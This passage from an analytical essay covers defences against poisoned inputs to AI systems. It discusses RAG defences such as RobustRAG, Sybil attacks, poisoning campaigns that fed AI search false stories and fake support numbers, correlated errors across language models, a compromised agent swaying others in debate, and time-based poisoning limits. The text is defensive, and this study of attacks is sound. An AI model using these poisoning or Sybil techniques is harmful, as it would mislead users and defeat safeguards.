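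The main test assumed an attacker who knew the whole question, but an attacker who knew less also had some success. For long questions, documents that contained only two of the question's significant words (about a fifth of those words) still reached the top ten 39.5% of the time.

Sung and colleagues then rejected documents that repeated too many of the question's words. This removed the documents that contained the full question, but strict settings could also sharply reduce the quality of clean results, because legitimate documents about a subject use the same words as questions about it.

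These collections lacked the spam defences that web search engines have developed over decades. Shen and colleagues rely on those defences when they trust high-ranked pages more. The results of Sung and colleagues are therefore a better guide to a company's own document store, if outsiders can add to it, than to the open web. On the web, an attacker may instead run many pages at once, which every method here counts as separate documents.

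### The cost of reading documents separately

RobustRAG needs a model call for each group of documents, and its keyword version needs one more at the end. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each call reads only a tenth of the text. Xiang and colleagues measured answers that took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual. Quan and colleagues measured a bigger slowdown on Natural Questions, where RobustRAG took 3.15 seconds instead of the usual 0.49 and RAGSentinel took 0.99. Tan and colleagues report about 27 seconds for RobustRAG and 6 for PRA-RAG on their own equipment. The slowdown would be greater for a research agent such as STORM, which retrieved 28 pages per question on average, because each page would need its own answer.

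The loss on questions that need several documents is harder to fix with computing power. Suppose someone asks where a bridge's designer was born, and one document names the designer while another gives her birthplace. With RobustRAG, the model would answer "I don't know" for each document because neither contains the full answer. Pairing ten documents at random would put the two needed ones together only one time in nine. Using groups of five raises that to four in nine but leaves only two groups, and a single bad document can control one of them.

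HotpotQA is a collection of questions of this kind. Quan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on it with three language models and no attack. Accuracy was 55% to 57%, compared with 71% to 76% for the undefended systems. On Natural Questions, where one document usually suffices, accuracy fell by only 6 to 11 points. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 11 points with one model but rose by 2 points with Mistral. Their undefended Mistral system answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

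When an answer is split across two documents, letting the model read the selected documents together helps only if both are selected. In its tests, ReliabilityRAG discarded every document that led the model to answer "I don't know" when read alone, which could remove both. RAGSentinel always drops at least half of the documents, and its accuracy on HotpotQA was 2 to 15 points below the undefended system's, depending on the model.

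Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into steps, first asking who designed the bridge and then where she was born. Each step could have its own certificate, but the final answer would be certified only if both steps were. If 38% of answers were certified at each step, and the two steps were independent, about 14% of final answers would be certified.

These defenses can also reject a true fact that appears in only one document. Suppose the bridge closed this morning. It is open according to nine older pages and closed according to one news report. With ten answers and a threshold of 2, RobustRAG drops "closed" and gives the wrong answer, although nobody has attacked. ReliabilityRAG would choose the nine older pages because they agree. As with the loan score of 100, the inputs alone can't show whether the one that disagrees is compromised. Checking the bridge operator's website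 might settle the question, but sorting by date would not, because attackers can fake dates.

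## What counts as one input

Every guarantee so far assumes that an attacker can control at most k inputs. The argument that the result is then safe has four steps.

1. The inputs are separate, so whoever controls one has no hold over the others.
2. An attacker controls at most k of them.
3. Enough of the other inputs are right.
4. The aggregation rule limits what k inputs can do, so the result is right too.

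The proofs cover only the last step. The first three steps are claims about the world, and we can rarely tell from the inputs alone whether those claims are true. For example, nine loan scores look the same whether they come from nine companies or from one company trading under nine names.

### One party under many names

A computer that deals with strangers over a network can identify them only by the names they give. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, calls the party behind a name an entity and the name an identity. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities. Douceur argues that nobody can reliably prevent this in a large network without a trusted authority that certifies which entity is behind each identity.

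Without an authority, newcomers can prove they are separate parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a server could send every identity a different puzzle that takes a minute of computing to solve. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 members. The puzzles must also all arrive at once, because if the server tests newcomers one at a time, a single machine can pass under any number of new names.

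Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, five colluding members can admit as many invented newcomers as they like. Even one weak attacker can gain extra identities if the honest members run their tests at different times. With 100 honest members and the same five-member rule, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five and end up with 20.

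A robust rule withstands fewer attackers when each attacker can hold several identities. Suppose 100 parties take part and the rule works as long as fewer than a third of the identities are compromised. If every party has one identity, the rule withstands 33 attackers. If each attacker has ten, four attackers hold 40 identities out of 136, or 29%, but five hold 50 out of 145, or 34%, and the rule fails. Under Douceur's simpler and slightly stricter formula, a system that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates a share φ/g of bad parties if each bad party can present g identities.

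Open training runs resemble the networks Douceur had in mind. Computing a gradient takes work, so it could serve as the puzzle if the server can check it. The guarantee would then depend on the attacker's share of the computing power rather than the number of attackers. A group of hobbyists with one graphics card each would have little protection against someone who rented a few hundred.

### False stories on several sites

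Publishing a web page takes much less work than computing gradients. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers from web pages, told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited two pages: a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post falsehoods for AI systems to pick up.

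AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the posts, which gives Vance's age as 205 and cites an article written in red crayon. That post would hardly have fooled a reader. The article on WKNA49 repeated the story as a news report, so it looked like a second source when it was a copy of the first. None of the accounts establishes how many posts the group needed, or whether the article would have been enough without them.

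According to a version of DuckDuckGo's help pages from before the incident, Search Assist generates each answer from one or two sources, which it cites. No rule can protect an answer built from two inputs if one may be false, because two conflicting inputs have no majority. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the system, and corrected the answer.

Other campaigns aim to make money. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz into false customer-service numbers for airlines, banks and travel companies. People who ask an AI system how to cancel a flight may get the number of a call centre that overcharges them. The researchers found active attacks on 374 brands, with thousands of new posts a day on social networks and on government and university sites. AI systems kept using cached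 copies of posts that had been deleted.

Lasker points out that people trust such a number because several sources appear to confirm it. A defence based on agreement among documents would fail in the same way, because the same false number on a government site, a university site and a social network would count as three sources. Globes does not report how often AI systems repeated the numbers. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, which closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Google told them that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover misleading AI output.

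### One source in every record

An attacker limited to one source can still corrupt every record in the training data. Suppose a flood-warning system learns from ten sensors along a river, and each record has one column per sensor. Someone who tampers with one sensor compromises 100% of the records by changing one number in each. Splitting the records among many models and having them vote gives no protection, because every model learns from the bad column.

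Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, split the data by column instead, a method they call feature partition aggregation. Each model uses only its own set of columns in both training and prediction, so a compromised column can change at most one vote. If ten models with one sensor each vote 8 to 2 for a flood warning, an attacker who controls two sensors can at most narrow the vote to 6 to 4, and the warning stands. This holds whether the attacker falsifies the training readings, the live ones or both.

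They compared their certificates with those of the best earlier method, which covers only changes to the input at prediction time and holds only with high probability. On a weather dataset, the median certificate covered 4 altered features, compared with 1 for the earlier method. On a dataset of house prices it covered 3 compared with 1, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs 13 pixels compared with 10. They report little or no loss of accuracy relative to that method. Splitting columns should reduce accuracy more where the columns matter in combination. For example, a model given only rainfall can't learn that heavy rain is dangerous mainly when the river is already high.

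Columns controlled by the same party have to go to the same model. If one weather station reports both temperature and humidity, for example, splitting them between two models would give the station two votes. Every model trains on the same labels, so whoever supplies the labels can influence all the models, which the method prevents a single sensor from doing. The main guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't alter the labels, and Hammoudeh and Lowd analyse altered labels separately.

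### When two wrong sensors outvote a right one

Inputs can also fail together without an attack. Airliners measure their angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, with small vanes on the fuselage. If the angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software acted on only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found that someone had probably miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair. Less than five months later, a false reading from one sensor contributed to the crash of a second 737 MAX, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people. Boeing's revised software compares the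 two sensors and stays inactive if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. With two readings, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which reading is right, so the safe response is to do nothing.

An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, and its flight computers can reject one that disagrees with the other two. On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, France, on a check flight. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting the sensors as the procedure required. According to the final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, water from the rinse froze inside two of the sensors during the flight, and both stuck at similar angles. The flight computers rejected the third sensor's correct readings because the other two agreed. When the pilots slowed the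 aircraft at low altitude to test its stall protection, the protection did not activate. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The BEA also blamed the crew for improvising the test and continuing it below the speeds in their own instructions.

A vote among three sensors still works if one fails. The rinse was one event, but it made two sensors fail, so failures here should have been counted by cause.

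### How many votes nine models are worth

Suppose a lender replaces its nine scoring companies with nine language models, each of which reads the loan application and votes. If all nine tend to be fooled by the same kind of forged payslip, they are worth fewer than nine independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number is

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two models' votes, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for identical ones.

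The formula for n_eff comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance σ² and each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of n votes is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is n_eff. For nine models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8.

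| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a hundred models are worth no more than two.

This measures precision, and the chance of a wrong majority also depends on how the models come to agree. If each of nine models is right 80% of the time and they are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that on half of the applications all nine respond to the same feature and give the same verdict, still right 80% of the time, and that they judge the other half independently. The correlation is 0.5, and the majority is right 89% of the time. If instead some applications are simply harder than others for every model, the same correlation can bring the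 figure down to about 83%. (This last case assumes that the difficulty follows a beta distribution.)

In the example with shared verdicts, the nine models are unanimously wrong on at least one application in ten, and those wrong decisions would have the strongest certificates.

### Evidence of shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models' answers to multiple-choice questions and finds that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong. More accurate models have more correlated errors. Some of the agreement has an obvious cause, as when one model was built from another. But one of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two. An operator who bought one model from each company would have had good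 reason to think they were independent.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because an operator can't know which model is best without an answer key. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because 15 models guessing independently on four-option questions would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

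*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looks at models from different companies on 46 graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both models' confidence tended to be high, so a rule that accepted only confident answers would have let these errors through. The sample is small, and at least one comparison, based on 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant.

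An operator can measure how often two models fail alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) asks each model the same question five times and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. In an example where the right answer is A, one model answers C three times and A twice, and the other answers C twice, D once and A twice. Both answers are correct in 4 of the 25 pairs, which leaves 21 with at least one wrong answer. Both answers are C in 6 of those, so the measure is 6/21, or 0.29. It is high only if the models are often wrong on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers.

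### Agents that read one another's messages

Voting limits a compromised model to one vote only if the other models can't read what it writes. Many systems have the models discuss a question before they answer. Discussion can help because one model may notice an error that the rest have missed, but it also exposes every model to any false argument that one of them makes.

Suppose eight honest agents are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and a ninth is compromised and always votes for the wrong answer. If the agents vote without communicating, at least five of the nine votes are right 94% of the time. Now suppose the compromised agent first sends the others one message, which changes a right answer to the wrong one 30% of the time. Each honest agent is then right 56% of the time, and the majority is right only 50% of the time, even though the attacker still has just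 one vote.

The 30% is only an illustration, and the true figure will depend on the models and the task. It could be high. When Xiang and colleagues planted one instruction among ten retrieved passages, a small model followed it on nearly every question, and a message from another agent is also text the model has to read. In the worst case, one message changes all eight honest votes, so a proof that counts votes gives no protection. Having each agent judge the answers for itself, as in the method for faulty agents in the first section, reduces the risk, but the model making the judgement has still read the message.

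Operators can keep the guarantee by recording every agent's vote before any discussion and counting only those votes, but they lose whatever the discussion would have added. The agents also need separate evidence. If nine agents each search the web and find the same forged article, the forger can influence all nine votes even though the agents never exchanged a message.

### Counting owners instead of inputs

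One reply to the Sybil argument is to limit the weight of each owner, however many inputs it supplies. Existing methods can do this. For example, when models trained on separate shards vote, a contributor who uploads 20 examples might reach 20 shards, which is more than a certificate for 19 changes covers. If the operator assigns shards by contributor instead of by example, all 20 examples go to one shard, and the same certificate covers 19 contributors. The shards will be less even in size, because some contributors supply far more data than others.

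A cap of this kind depends on the operator knowing who owns what. Website addresses are a poor guide to this. The scammers in the Globes report posted on government and university sites that they did not own, so a cap per site would have counted each site as a separate, reputable source. Treating all of Reddit as one owner causes the opposite problem, because it counts millions of unconnected people as a single source.

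Verified identity would give the operator better information about which inputs come from the same party. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* finds that certification by a trusted authority is the most common proposal, and describes it as the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks. The main difficulty is making sure that each party gets exactly one certificate. Every identity also depends on the authority, so anyone who compromises it can create as many identities as they want.

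Some systems depend on such an authority in ways that are not obvious. Douceur describes a storage network that identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organizations that assign them. A proposed privacy feature that let a machine change its address would have removed much of the protection this provided, although the feature's designers had nothing to do with the storage network.

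Verification also shows only that accounts belong to different people, not that those people act independently. AdNews reported in August 2026 that r/poisonai had 46,000 followers. If most of those accounts belong to different people, most of them would pass an identity check. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts clearly satire.

The evidence on shared errors suggests choosing models for a committee by how rarely they fail together on the operator's own questions. The usual advice is to buy from varied suppliers, but models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes. There may be a trade-off with accuracy, because the most accurate models also share the most errors. A less accurate model can still be worth adding if it is wrong on different questions from the others.

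### Limits based on time

All of these replies try to count attackers or inputs correctly. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit the time an attack lasts, because someone who can post one false page can usually post a thousand. They define an attack's duration as the time between its first and last poisoned example, and its earliness as how long before the end of data collection it began. Their guarantees hold for any number of poisoned examples within those limits.

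The temporal aggregation defence trains a new model in each period on the data from the last n periods, and the k most recent models vote (k here is the number of models, not of compromised inputs). An attack that began τ periods ago can affect only the last τ models. An attack that lasted τ periods at some earlier time can affect at most τ + n − 1 models, because each period's data is used to train n models.

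Suppose a company trains a model every month on the last three months of data and takes a majority vote of the latest 25 models. An attack lasting four months can affect at most 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 of them. If the vote is 19 to 6, the attacker can at most narrow it to 13 to 12, so the answer stays the same however many examples the attacker planted.

This relies on attackers being unable to make a new example look old, though they can choose when to post it. An attacker who runs a website can easily fake the publication dates on its pages. The date on which the operator's own software first saw a page is much safer, and Wang and Feizi suggest using it for data that is collected continuously. It doesn't help with a collection downloaded all at once, because every page then has the same first-seen date.

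Each model also learns from only a short stretch of time. To test the method, Wang and Feizi use 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, which the models sort into 41 categories. The headlines span 71 months, an average of about 2,700 a month, and most categories appear in only some of the months. A model trained on three months of headlines may therefore be tested on categories missing from its training data, and older models in the vote may have learned only categories that have since disappeared.

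An attacker can get past the limit by continuing for long enough. Reddit users created r/poisonai in January 2026, and the group was still active in August. In the example above, an eight-month campaign could reach ten of the 25 models, and the decision would be certain to stay the same only if the vote without the campaign would have been 23 to 2 or better.
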